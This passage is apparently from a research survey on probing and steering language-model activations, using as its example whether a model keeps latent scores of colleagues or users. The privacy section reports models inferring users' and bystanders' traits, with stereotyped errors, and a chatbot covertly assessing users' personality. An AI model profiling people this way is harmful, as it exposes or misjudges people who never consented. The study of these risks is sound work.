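Incomplete texts have the opposite problem, a low ceiling. Suppose every text leaves out the comparison between the fourth and fifth people, here Ana and Dee. A reader then knows the order within a group of four and within a group of three, but not which group ranks higher. If both arrangements are equally likely, the ceiling drops from 1 to 0.25, while the simple count sets a floor of 0.22. A probe score of 0.24 would be close to the ceiling, but no realistic experiment could distinguish it from the floor.

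### What the wording gave away about users

Floors matter most when the texts were written to display the trait. Chen and colleagues had language models play users with a given attribute, for example by asking for a conversation with a male user that reflected his gender. Their probes were highly accurate on conversations left out of training. Accuracy tended to be higher in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text.

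Garg trained simple classifiers on the same conversations using only short runs of words and letters, with no language model:

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording-only floor (95% interval) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.33 |

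The reading probes' accuracies (0.94–0.98) are all within the uncertainty of their floors (0.92–0.98), and every control probe is below its floor. U is almost meaningless here because the floors are so close to perfect accuracy. A difference of two or three points is large compared with the remaining gap, so U ranges from −1.17 to 0.27.

The floors were about as high when Garg used only the users' side of the conversations, so the clues were in what the simulated users wrote. Some of these clues came from the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

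Garg adds that this does not show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. The wording revealed the attributes so clearly that a probe would have scored well whether or not the model had one. To separate the two cases, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute. The rise in accuracy with depth doesn't settle the question either, because later layers may only make clues in the wording easier for a simple probe to detect.

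Some other probes did pass Garg's test. Earlier researchers had reported a direction in activations that separates true statements from false ones. On statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, Garg's classifiers were 97–99% accurate using only the wording, so a probe's success there meant little. But when trained on those statements and tested on translations between Spanish and English, the classifiers fell to chance, while the published probes were still 97% accurate. A similar test for a carefulness probe could train it on explicit comparisons and then check whether it predicts ranks from contest results.

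### From a probe to a direction

A good probe may still be a poor guide to what the model uses. A probe gives each direction in the activations a weight, and Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why the weights can mislead. If the probe works with uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In any finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small covariance with the target. Without the penalty (λ = 0), dividing this covariance by a tiny variance gives a large weight, so the probe may depend mostly on directions in which the activations hardly vary and which the model does not use.

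Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took the activations for one person, replaced their position along the probe's direction with a second person's, and checked whether the model's estimate of the birth decade moved to the second person's. The unregularised probe had an R² of 0.93, but using its direction was no better than doing nothing, and the estimates were typically 3.7 decades off. A strongly regularised probe had an R² of only 0.75, yet its direction reduced the error to 2.7 decades. Part of the unregularised probe's higher R² must come from overfitting, because the researchers trained and scored it on the same 8,000 examples. Even a direction chosen specifically to move the answers left an error of 2.5 decades, so no single direction at that layer fully controlled them.

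The same risk is high for the audit team. The 14 texts from the previous section give only 98 sets of activations, and each set may contain thousands of numbers, so an unregularised probe could fit any ranks perfectly. The team can easily generate more texts, however, because seven names can appear in 5,040 different orders.

The mean difference, an alternative to a probe's direction, is the average activations for people near the top of the order minus the average for people near the bottom. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the mean difference and the best probe's direction, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for changing behaviour were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading the concept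 were. So it makes sense to choose the direction by its effect on answers in a validation set, then test it on new texts.

### Erasing, writing and swapping scores

Let h be the activations at a person's last mention and u the chosen direction, scaled to length 1. The person's position along the direction is h·u. To change it to some other value p, researchers compute:

h′ = h + (p − h·u) u

Changing p leaves everything at right angles to u the same, including most of what identifies the person. Setting p to the average for everyone erases the person's score, and setting it to another value writes a new one. Exchanging the person's p with a colleague's swaps their scores.

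Erasure tests whether the model's answers depend on the score only if it removes the information, and in Jiang's experiments it usually didn't. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, and in 58 of 60 cases its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The new probes could still predict the score because the model stores it redundantly. If a model stores Dee's score in two places, erasing one copy leaves the other, and whether the model's answers get worse depends on which copy it uses.

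Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions and training new probes until no probe does better than chance. On a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, this lowered the above-chance accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%. Removing only one direction at a time had suggested that the models hardly depended on the information. Most of the repeated removals in pretrained models reached their limit before the probes fell to chance, so complete erasure might have lowered accuracy even further.

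Sentences comparing people stay in the prompt, where later layers can read them again, so researchers need to erase the score wherever a name occurs and in every later layer. Russin and colleagues did much the same with the rank direction for familiar places.

Writing a new score gives a more specific prediction. Suppose researchers move Dee from fifth place to a position between Ben and Gus. The model should now rank Dee above Gus and Ana, but still below Ben. If it ranks Dee above everyone, the intervention was too strong or had a more general effect. The model should also name Dee less often when asked who is less careful. If it names Dee more often both when asked who is more careful and when asked who is less careful, the intervention has only drawn attention to the name.

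Swapping scores avoids unnatural values, since both come from the model's own activations. Swapping whole sets of activations would not work, because the names would move too. Suppose researchers swap only the scores of Ben and Dee. If the model answers by comparing scores, the order of the middle five changes from Ben, Gus, Ana, Dee, Cem to Dee, Gus, Ana, Ben, Cem. The text leaves six of their ten pairs unstated, and the swap predicts a change in exactly three of them:

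| Unstated pair | Original answer to who is more careful | Answer after swapping Ben's and Dee's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Ana | Ben | Ana |
| Ben and Dee | Ben | Dee |
| Gus and Dee | Gus | Dee |
| Ben and Cem | Ben | Ben |
| Gus and Cem | Gus | Gus |
| Ana and Cem | Ana | Ana |

If the model instead links sentences without using the scores, none of the six answers should change. General disruption should affect all six about equally.

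*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives another reason to prefer swaps. According to the paper, writing shows that a direction helps produce the output and erasure shows that it is necessary, but neither shows how many dimensions the model uses. Swaps do, because researchers can see whether exchanging one number is enough or whether they have to exchange several. The number of dimensions matters here because a score is a single number, and a model might instead keep a richer description of each colleague, of which a position on a line is only one part.

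Chen and colleagues changed a chatbot's responses by adding their control probes' directions to ten of its layers. They then asked GPT-4 to match pairs of responses to the attributes they had written in. It succeeded for 93–100% of the 30 questions per attribute, compared with 80–93% for the reading probes. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had previously suggested some. This evidence doesn't depend on the probes' accuracy, so Garg's floors don't undermine it. But the intervention was strong, and a model may respond to a push in a direction that it rarely uses in ordinary conversations.

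### Controls for a change in the activations

Any large enough change to the activations will affect the output, so researchers need to compare the chosen direction with random ones. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the events in stories, even a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the chosen direction still had a clear effect, moving the measure up by 23.7 points or down by 17.8 relative to the random direction. The effect of one random direction is weak evidence about the effects of others, so a test of a direction for people's traits should compare it with many.

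Activations should also vary about as much along the random directions as along the probe's, because erasing a direction along which they hardly vary changes little, whether or not that direction is relevant. Jiang included random directions matched in this way. Another useful control is a direction trained to predict something irrelevant, such as each person's place in the closing sentence.

Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect, measured by how much an intervention changes the model's next-word predictions after neutral sentences. Otherwise, a direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more. They caution that two interventions with the same side effect on neutral text may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

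The most informative control for the audit team is a second trait. Each text could also rank the seven people by speed, in an unrelated order. Raising Dee's carefulness score should then change the model's answers about carefulness but not its answers about speed. If the model also describes Dee as faster, kinder and taller, the direction probably represents something like general merit or prominence. That could still be a latent score, but not a score for carefulness. The probe should likewise predict the order of carefulness better than the order of speed.

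### What each result supports

The three claims about scoring were that a model can state an order, that its activations encode a score, and that the score affects its behaviour unprompted. Each needs different evidence:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model orders unstated middle pairs correctly | It can state the order | Whether it encodes a score |
| A probe beats the floor on new names, orders and wordings | The activations encode information about the order | Whether the model uses the information |
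| A probe does no better than the floor | Little, unless the same method finds orders known to be there | Whether the model encodes a score in another layer or form |
| Erasure spoils the answers more than random erasure does | The model needs the erased information to state the order | Whether that information is a single number |
| Erasure succeeds but the answers stay correct | The model can state the order without that information | Whether it uses the information for other tasks |
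| Writing or swapping scores changes the answers as predicted | The scores can determine the stated order | Whether they affect anything unprompted |
| Writing or swapping scores changes the audit plan | The scores can affect behaviour unprompted | How much they normally do |

Researchers can often read a score inside a model without being able to change the model's behaviour through it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that four models encoded which concepts belong under which others, but the directions that encoded this varied widely in how much they controlled the models' words.

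Failed probes are easy to overinterpret. In one of Sion's tests, a probe for an option the model had not chosen was right for 2% of pairs, while a baseline using only the text and the model's choice was right for 19.5%. Sion didn't conclude that the model failed to represent the option, because a failure shows only that this probe didn't work in the place tested. Researchers can make a failure more informative by first running the same procedure on a familiar order, such as countries by population. If the probe finds the order of the countries but not of the colleagues, the failure is less likely to be due to an insensitive method.

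The last row of the table requires one more measurement, which compares the effect of swapping Ben's and Dee's scores with the effect of swapping their names throughout the comparisons in the text. Suppose swapping the names changes the second checker from Dee to Ben in 60% of plans, and swapping only the scores does so in 15%. The score would then account for roughly a quarter of the comparisons' effect. The rest would come from other information in the activations or from the model using the sentences directly.

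*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* trains one compact vector to both read and write the model's representation of a user, but applying this to colleagues in a text would require a separate position for each name.

### When only the answers are available

Most people who test commercial models see only the models' output. They can still check whether a model states an order correctly. They can also swap two names throughout the comparisons, leaving the request unchanged, to test whether the comparisons affect an audit plan. But they can't tell whether the effect came through a score inside the model because, as Sion notes more generally, a choice does not reveal the process that produced it.

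Some patterns in the answers can narrow the possibilities. Testers could describe the same order as a chain of neighbours in one text and as all 21 pairs in another. A model with precise scores should produce similar plans from both texts, while a model that reacts to individual sentences may give more weight to people who often appear on the favourable side. Similar plans would be consistent with a score but wouldn't prove that one exists, because a model could also rebuild the order by linking sentences as it writes. If a service reports the probabilities of possible answers, these can reveal weak preferences that aren't visible in the final choice.

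Poor answers don't show that a score is missing, either. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that models can encode which of two things causes the other even when their yes-or-no answers don't express it. A tester could run the full set of internal tests on an open model that gives similar answers, but similar answers don't guarantee a similar mechanism.

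## What has been found about users and about people mentioned in text

No published study seems to have given a language model statements such as "Ana is more careful than Ben", read a score for each person from its activations, and altered those scores to see what changes. A small or very recent study could have gone unnoticed. Several studies have done parts of this. Studies of users have read and altered attributes in a model's activations, but the cues were foods, hobbies and plain statements rather than comparisons. Studies of ordering have used comparisons, but these concerned height, places in a line or facts that models learned in training.

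Russin and colleagues' experiments on people's heights are still the closest to the audit team case. Jiang and Zhai also used ordered lists of named people, with up to 1,024 names, but the order was based on who stood in front of whom. They examined only the models' answers. Neither task requires judging anyone's character.

### Stereotyped cues about users

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, assembled 14,000 conversations from templates to control every cue about the user. Each simulated user says hello and then asks for advice in six rounds. Some users state their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status at the start, and others don't. The users later mention things that are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup. The researchers gave these conversations to three small open models.

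The probes were trained only on the opening messages, with "no information" as one of the possible answers, and then applied later in the conversations. When users had not stated their race, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian in 7.4% of conversations with neutral items and 98.8% of those with items stereotypically associated with Asian people. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were zero and 24.6%.

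The design avoids a weakness of Chen and colleagues' conversations, in which the wording alone revealed the attribute. Word counts could distinguish talk of miso soup from talk of bread, but these probes were trained on neither, so the link between the food and the group must have come from the model's activations. It is less clear that the model inferred anything about the user. The word "miso" may activate a representation of Japan regardless of who is speaking, and a probe for "Asian" could detect that. The researchers also inserted a sentence beginning "I think the race of this user is" before each reading, so the readings show what the model infers once the text mentions race.

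The models rarely stated their inferences about a user's race, but these inferences sometimes affected what they wrote. When asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating a group at the start did not always prevent stereotyped inferences. When users gave their gender and then mentioned things associated with another gender, the probe for Llama indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected such errors by pushing the activations towards the group the user had stated. When users had not stated a group, pushing the activations towards "no information" generally made the stereotyped group appear even more often in the models' indirect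 answers. Replacing a mistaken inference may therefore be easier than removing it.

The closest thing to a relational cue in these conversations is "My friends always joke about me being lazy". It reports what the user's friends say, but it doesn't say that the user is lazier than they are. The study treated laziness as a stereotype of low socioeconomic status and did not measure how lazy the models took the user to be. It also didn't include neutral character traits for comparison, because the researchers couldn't find any free of stereotypes.

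### Beliefs that show in later answers

If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has apparently inferred that the user lives in Japan. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a revealed belief. The paper, from the AI research organisation Transluce, used such beliefs as the standard for reading a model's activations. For the audit team, the equivalent would be asking the model for a plan and noting who gets the final sign-off.

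Researchers have trained decoders instead of a separate probe for each attribute. A decoder is a copy of the model that receives another copy's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user. In the training examples, a hidden instruction gave the model a fact about the user, for instance that they exercise a few times a month. The user then asked a related question, such as how many calories to eat. The decoder received only the activations from the user's question, so it could not read the instruction directly, although those activations might still carry a copy of its contents. The decoder also worked on attributes that the researchers had left out of its training.

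The researchers then tested the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B on real conversations from the PRISM dataset. It matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time, and the user's reported gender 61% of the time. A model can evidently be consistently wrong about its user, so a probe trained on facts about users may be a poor measure of what the model has inferred.

Revealed beliefs are also hard to measure. When the researchers asked Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whatever the conversation was about. They found only two requests that gave usable answers about gender for the 8B model, and none for the 70B model or for other attributes. They also kept only the conversations in which both requests gave the same answer, so the 73% figure excludes users about whom the model was inconsistent.

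Accurately decoding an attribute from a model's activations does not guarantee that editing those activations will change the model's behaviour. A decoder that used activations from a single middle layer identified attributes about as well as one that used every layer. But when the researchers edited the activations until the single-layer decoder's prediction changed, the model's behaviour hardly changed. The same procedure with the all-layer decoder did change the behaviour for most of the attribute values they tried.

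As a further check, the team used a separate method to find small groups of neurons that affected which country the model placed the user in, including 14 for France and 8 for South Korea. Increasing the activity of a country's neurons made the model more likely to place the user there, and the decoders' readings shifted to match, although the decoders had not been trained on such changes. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the decoders were reading something the model uses. All the attributes concerned the user, and none of the cues compared the user with anyone else.

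### One map for reading and one for writing

Choi and colleagues trained their decoders to read the model, then tested whether the decoders could also change it. Holmov and colleagues trained for reading and changing at the same time, in a method they call Belief Self-Distillation. One copy of the model reads a conversation. A second copy sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, for example about their income, so on its own it could only guess.

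Two sets of weights connect the copies. The read map, A, compresses the first copy's activations at the end of the conversation, h, into a short list of numbers, v. The write map, B, adds v to the second copy's activations, g:

v = A h

g′ = g + B v

In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers and v has 128. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model itself, until the second copy gives the same answers as a model that has read the conversation. v must contain whatever information about the user those answers depend on, because the second copy has no other source for it.

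To rewrite a belief, say from male to female, the researchers averaged v over conversations with each belief and added the difference to the model's activations through B. They tried 86 such changes, on 50 conversations each, and counted how often the model's answer changed. For comparison, they used differences between averages of the raw activations, and random directions:

| Model | Learned maps | Raw activations | Random direction |
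|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

A researcher using only raw activations could easily have concluded that Llama's answers hardly depend on any stored belief about the user. Replacing B with a random map of the same kind made the method less effective for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama, so the location where the belief is written matters as well as its content. The maps have an advantage in this test because the researchers trained them on the same kind of multiple-choice question. For other kinds of output, such as stories and film recommendations, the study gives only examples.

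One of the 13 attributes, whether the user's reasoning is simple, moderate or sophisticated, is close to competence. Rewriting this attribute changed every answer in Llama and 55% to 60% of answers in the other two models. The attribute describes one person's level, and the model inferred it from how that person wrote, so the result doesn't show how a model would handle a comparison such as "Ana always catches what I miss".

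The changes were not very selective. When the researchers rewrote one attribute in Llama, an average of 37% of its answers about the other 12 attributes changed too. Some of these changes may have occurred because the researchers used the strength that changed the most answers about the target attribute. Others may be reasonable, since a user's education, for example, is evidence about their income. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

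All three models barely distinguished four attributes: good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, and a conversational rather than hostile manner. The directions for these attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. How readily a model refused harmful requests depended on the intentions it inferred.

The vector v was mostly the same for every user, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the average vector. That average decoded as a middle-income, apolitical European man with good intentions, but only the intentions were decoded with high confidence. A reading of "male" may therefore reflect only the model's default. The model could have a similar default for colleagues, so researchers need to know what can be decoded about Dee from its activations when the text says nothing about her work.

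Users differ from this average in fairly similar ways across the three models. When the researchers rotated one model's vectors to line up with another's and transferred a belief, the second model's probe read it correctly in 53–54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. This gives some support to testing an open model in place of a closed one, though all three models were of similar size.

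### From planted cues to ordinary conversation

Planted cues allow clean experiments, but probes trained on them may work only on planted cues. Holmov and colleagues tested this by adding statements such as "I don't have much money" to ordinary requests and training probes on the resulting activations. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight and is 1 for a perfect probe. Guessing would score about 0.34.

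| Model | Trained on statements, tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on natural conversations | Trained and tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The researchers take this as a sign that models may represent stated attributes differently from those they infer. A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that the probes learned to recognise particular phrases. Each attribute value had only four phrasings, used in both training and testing, so a probe could score 0.99 this way. Probes trained on natural conversations also did reasonably well on the planted statements, scoring 0.72 for Llama, which suggests that the two kinds of representation have something in common.

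Either way, the drop is a reason for caution about the 98.8% in *Reading Between the Prompts*, since those probes also learned from short, explicit introductions. The same caution applies to the audit team, because a probe trained on sentences like "Ana is more careful than Ben" might fail on an email thread in which Cem keeps waiting for Ben's approval.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, got much weaker results from real conversations. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 34,500 conversations from users who had reported their age, gender, education and other characteristics. They put all of a person's conversations in the same split, so a probe could not succeed by recognising that person's style. The probes generally did better than guessing in the later layers, but most of Gemma's macro-F1 scores on the larger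 dataset stayed below 0.3.

These low scores don't contradict the 0.70 in Holmov and colleagues' study, because these probes predicted what users had reported about themselves, while the probes in that study predicted what the model would say about them. If someone's questions about coffee shops reveal little about their education, even a perfect reader would score low at predicting what they reported. The model could still have inferred "university", as Llama-3.1-8B did for 94% of users in the Belief Self-Distillation data.

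*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* also tested whether the models used what they inferred. The researchers added a new question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a job offer. The preceding conversation changed the suggested salary by up to $20,000. But where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged about $360. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did.

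The same thing could happen in an audit test. If a message about Dee's mistakes leads to a more cautious plan, the model may be responding to the topic of mistakes rather than to Dee. Swapping two names throughout the text helps rule this out, because it switches the people but keeps the topic the same.

Zhong and colleagues also kept the task fixed and changed only the user's supposed identity. The 280 identities included well-known AI figures and invented people at the same organisations. The invented people shifted the model's reported confidence in the same direction as the well-known figures, but by less, so an employer may have some effect even when the model doesn't recognise the person. The study involved no comparisons between people, and the researchers did not read activations.

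### People the model already knows about

The longest-running research on people outside the conversation concerns facts about famous people. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui looked for birth years in the activations of Llama 2 13B. Using seven directions in the activations, they could predict the year the model would give with an R² of 0.91. The same procedure could not predict the years when they shuffled them or replaced the activations with random numbers.

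They then pushed the activations along these directions. The main direction worked as a scale, though not a perfectly smooth one. Without a push, Llama 2 correctly gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Pushing one way along the main direction moved the answer to 1929, then 1932 and 1941. Pushing the other way moved it to 1887 and 1882, but a harder push produced 1619, and an even harder one brought it back to the 1800s.

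El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, then asked the model to compare two people, for example whether the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. They shifted the activations at the second name along the birth-year direction, and the model's answers changed more often than with a random direction. This experiment combines a comparison between people, a reading from activations and an intervention, as a test of the audit team would. But the researchers counted every changed answer, whichever way it changed. A stricter test would check that making Messi "older" leads the model to answer that he was born before Ronaldo.

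The larger difference from the audit team is that birth years are facts the model had learned in training. The prompt asked for a comparison but didn't provide one, so these studies don't show that a model can estimate how careful a stranger is after reading that she is more careful than Ben.

### Rankings that models decline to state

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small open models about sensitive characteristics of countries, occupations, political figures and invented people. The models usually decline to answer such questions, many of which have no reliable answer. The researchers recorded each model's activations while it read only that a document described, for example, a certain occupation. For many characteristics of countries and occupations, probes could predict from these activations what figure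 the model would give if it answered.

The researchers also had the models choose one from each pair of countries, occupations or politicians, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the choices. For two characteristics of occupations in the largest model, the rankings from these scores and from the probe correlated at more than 0.7. The researchers reported the best layer for each characteristic, which somewhat inflates the correlation. The match is still notable, because they trained the probe on single figures and derived the scores from comparisons.

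The paper concludes that models actively use the information, but the evidence doesn't establish this because the researchers did not alter any activations. The rankings, like the birth years, came from training, and the models in this study produced the comparisons rather than reading them.

Two results do bear on the audit team. A model that declines to rank the manager's colleagues may still encode a ranking, so a refusal isn't evidence that none exists. The probes also did much better on occupations than on politicians or invented names, and the researchers could not get the models to choose between invented names at all. If a text calls Ana a senior auditor, the model may draw on a ranking of jobs it already encodes, but the name "Ana" probably adds very little.

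Models may also store an order more than a set of levels. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) reports that language models can say which of two political parties leans further in some direction even when they can't say where either one stands. One explanation it considers is that training text contains the ordering but seldom the positions. Two scores of 58% in the paper looked equally good until the researchers compared each with the score a constant answer would have gotten, which shows why each kind of question needs its own baseline. The paper studies parties rather than people, but the manager's message likewise gives an order without levels.

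### Whether status labels bear on people

Barkett's film-review experiment uses a relational cue by labeling copies of a model "senior" and "junior". The junior copy deferred more often, but this does not necessarily mean that models infer competence from rank, as people do.

When Barkett paired a stronger model with a weaker one, the weaker model deferred in about 78% of trials whichever label it had. The labels mainly affected the stronger model, which deferred in 37% of trials when labeled the senior partner and about 75% when labeled the junior one. This makes it less likely that the labels work by changing a model's estimate of its partner's competence, because they should then have affected the weaker model too, unless it was already deferring about as often as it could.

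The label also assigned each model a role. A model called a trainee may defer because trainees are supposed to, without estimating how good its partner is. Barkett did not read activations, and the models never rated a person, so the study applies to the audit team only by analogy. A test of how models judge people would give the labels to two colleagues in a text and ask a model with no role of its own whose figures to trust.

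### How one comparison could affect other traits

The manager compared the team only on carefulness. A model might still treat Ana as more knowledgeable, more diligent or even kinder than Ben, because people who are high on one trait tend to be high on certain others, or are at least thought to be. Geng and colleagues provide the best evidence that a language model has learned these associations.

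One study tested whether traits that go together in people's ratings also have similar directions in a language model. It used volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on 385 scales, such as diligent–lazy and warm–cold. Two scales counted as close if characters who rated high on one also tended to rate high on the other. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct wrote replies in character for each end of a scale, and the difference between the average activations for the two ends was used as the direction for that trait. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the correlation between closeness in the ratings and similarity of the directions was 0.77.

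Synonyms account for only a small part of the match. The correlation was still 0.71 without pairs of traits that people treat as nearly the same. On a set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 when prompts included the names of well-known characters and 0.64 when they included only the trait. Two broad dimensions accounted for 59% of the variation in the model's trait directions. The larger was intellectual competence, which included diligent–lazy and vague–precise, and the other was warmth. In the 1960s, psychologists found much the same two dimensions in people's impressions of one another.

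To see how this could spread an inference, let u be the direction for carefulness and w the direction for another trait, both scaled to length 1. If reading the manager's message moves the activations for Ana by an amount d along u, her position on the other trait changes as well:

(h + d u)·w = h·w + d (u·w)

The last term is the spillover, which depends on u·w, the cosine similarity of the two directions. If the similarity is 0.6, a shift of 1 in carefulness also produces a shift of 0.6 in the other trait, though the text never mentioned that trait. If the directions are at right angles, there is no spillover. Carefulness should therefore spread mostly to traits such as diligence and precision, and less to warmth.

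Some spread is justified. Suppose carefulness and diligence have a correlation of 0.6 among accountants, a figure chosen only for illustration. With a standard normal prior, "Ana is more careful than Ben" puts Ana 0.34 above average in carefulness and Ben 0.34 below. The best estimates for diligence are 0.6 times as large, or 0.20 above and below:

| Trait | Correlation with carefulness | Ana | Ben | Chance that a comparison favours Ana |
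|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefulness | 1 | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| Diligence | 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Kindness | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.52 |

A model that moved all three estimates equally would be treating a remark about carefulness as a judgment of the whole person, which psychologists call a halo effect. Even a model that matched the human pattern exactly could misjudge someone, because the ratings record impressions rather than facts. The characters are also fictional, and traits may go together more consistently in fiction than in real people.

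No one knows whether any of this happens when a model reads a comparison. Geng and colleagues took their directions from text that the model wrote while playing someone with the trait, then applied them to lines spoken by 256 characters. The typical correlation with people's ratings was 0.33 over all 385 scales. In both cases, the person was the one speaking. Ana says nothing in the manager's message, and no one has tested whether the same directions can be read at a person's name when someone else is describing them.

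It is also unknown whether a change along one trait's direction would alter the model's answers about another trait. The closest evidence comes from Belief Self-Distillation, where rewriting one belief about a user changed many of the model's answers about other attributes. But those were attributes such as income and trust in AI, and the rewriting was an artificial intervention, much cruder than a sentence about who is more careful.

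## Judging the privacy and profiling risk

People who tell a chatbot about themselves decide what to type, but the manager's message ranks Dee last of four for carefulness without her knowledge or consent. She also can't correct what a model concludes from it. This is hard to avoid with relational cues, because comparing people means describing more than one of them.

*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists bystanders as the people whom attribute inference exposes. It also classifies 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences, of which fewer than 8% cover inference, leaks through AI agents or the gathering of scattered facts about a person. Even less research covers people in Dee's position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that affect people other than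 their user. Only eight of the 123 roles it records for those other people are for people who appear as information in someone else's messages or files.

An inference can harm Dee whether it is true or false. Suppose the manager adds that her work has slipped since she began leaving early on Thursdays, and a model infers that she is having medical treatment. If that is true, the model has exposed something she chose not to tell her employer. If she is leaving to collect a child from school, the model has wrongly attributed an illness to her, and she may lose work in the audit plan for no reason. More accurate inferences would reduce the second harm but expose her further in the first case.

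### How accurate the inferences are

Most of the evidence concerns demographic attributes. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as age and location from people's Reddit posts with high accuracy, even when the posts didn't state them. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) used less obvious material in *When Ads Become Profiles*. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash guess the attributes of 891 Australian Facebook users from the adverts Facebook had shown them. Its guesses about attributes such as education, employment and party preference beat estimates based on census data. They were also at least as good as people's guesses and cost less than a two-hundredth as much. Like the manager's message in Dee's case, the adverts were written by someone other than the person being profiled.

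Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which users stated their own demographics, then asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. They measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for perfect guesses:

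| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Classifier using simple features | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The simple classifier is the baseline. The language model did much better than the classifier at inferring country, partly because Brazilians often write in Portuguese, but barely better at inferring age.

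The model's errors followed stereotypes. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it often took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain, citing their technical skill or fluent English. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella conclude that such inference exposes users who fit the model's stereotypes and misrepresents those who don't. A third party could face either harm. If a model associates technical skill with men, it might also misjudge a woman whom a colleague describes as the better engineer, though the study did not test this.

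Carefulness is more like a personality trait than a demographic attribute, and personality is harder to infer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people talk with a GPT-4 chatbot, then compared the scores GPT-4 inferred for five personality traits with people's own questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.44 when the bot had instructions to draw out the user's personality, 0.22 when it was only getting to know the user, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People found the covert assessment as natural and pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat, so the experience gave them little reason to suspect they were being assessed.

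Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained classifiers on the ChatGPT logs of 668 people to predict whether each person was low, middle or high on a trait. The classifiers beat the baseline in several cases. On chats about relationships and personal reflection, for example, accuracy for extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline, a relative gain equivalent to a rise from 40% to 58%. Desmarais (2026) gives the highest accuracy as 60% in a news report on the study, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*.

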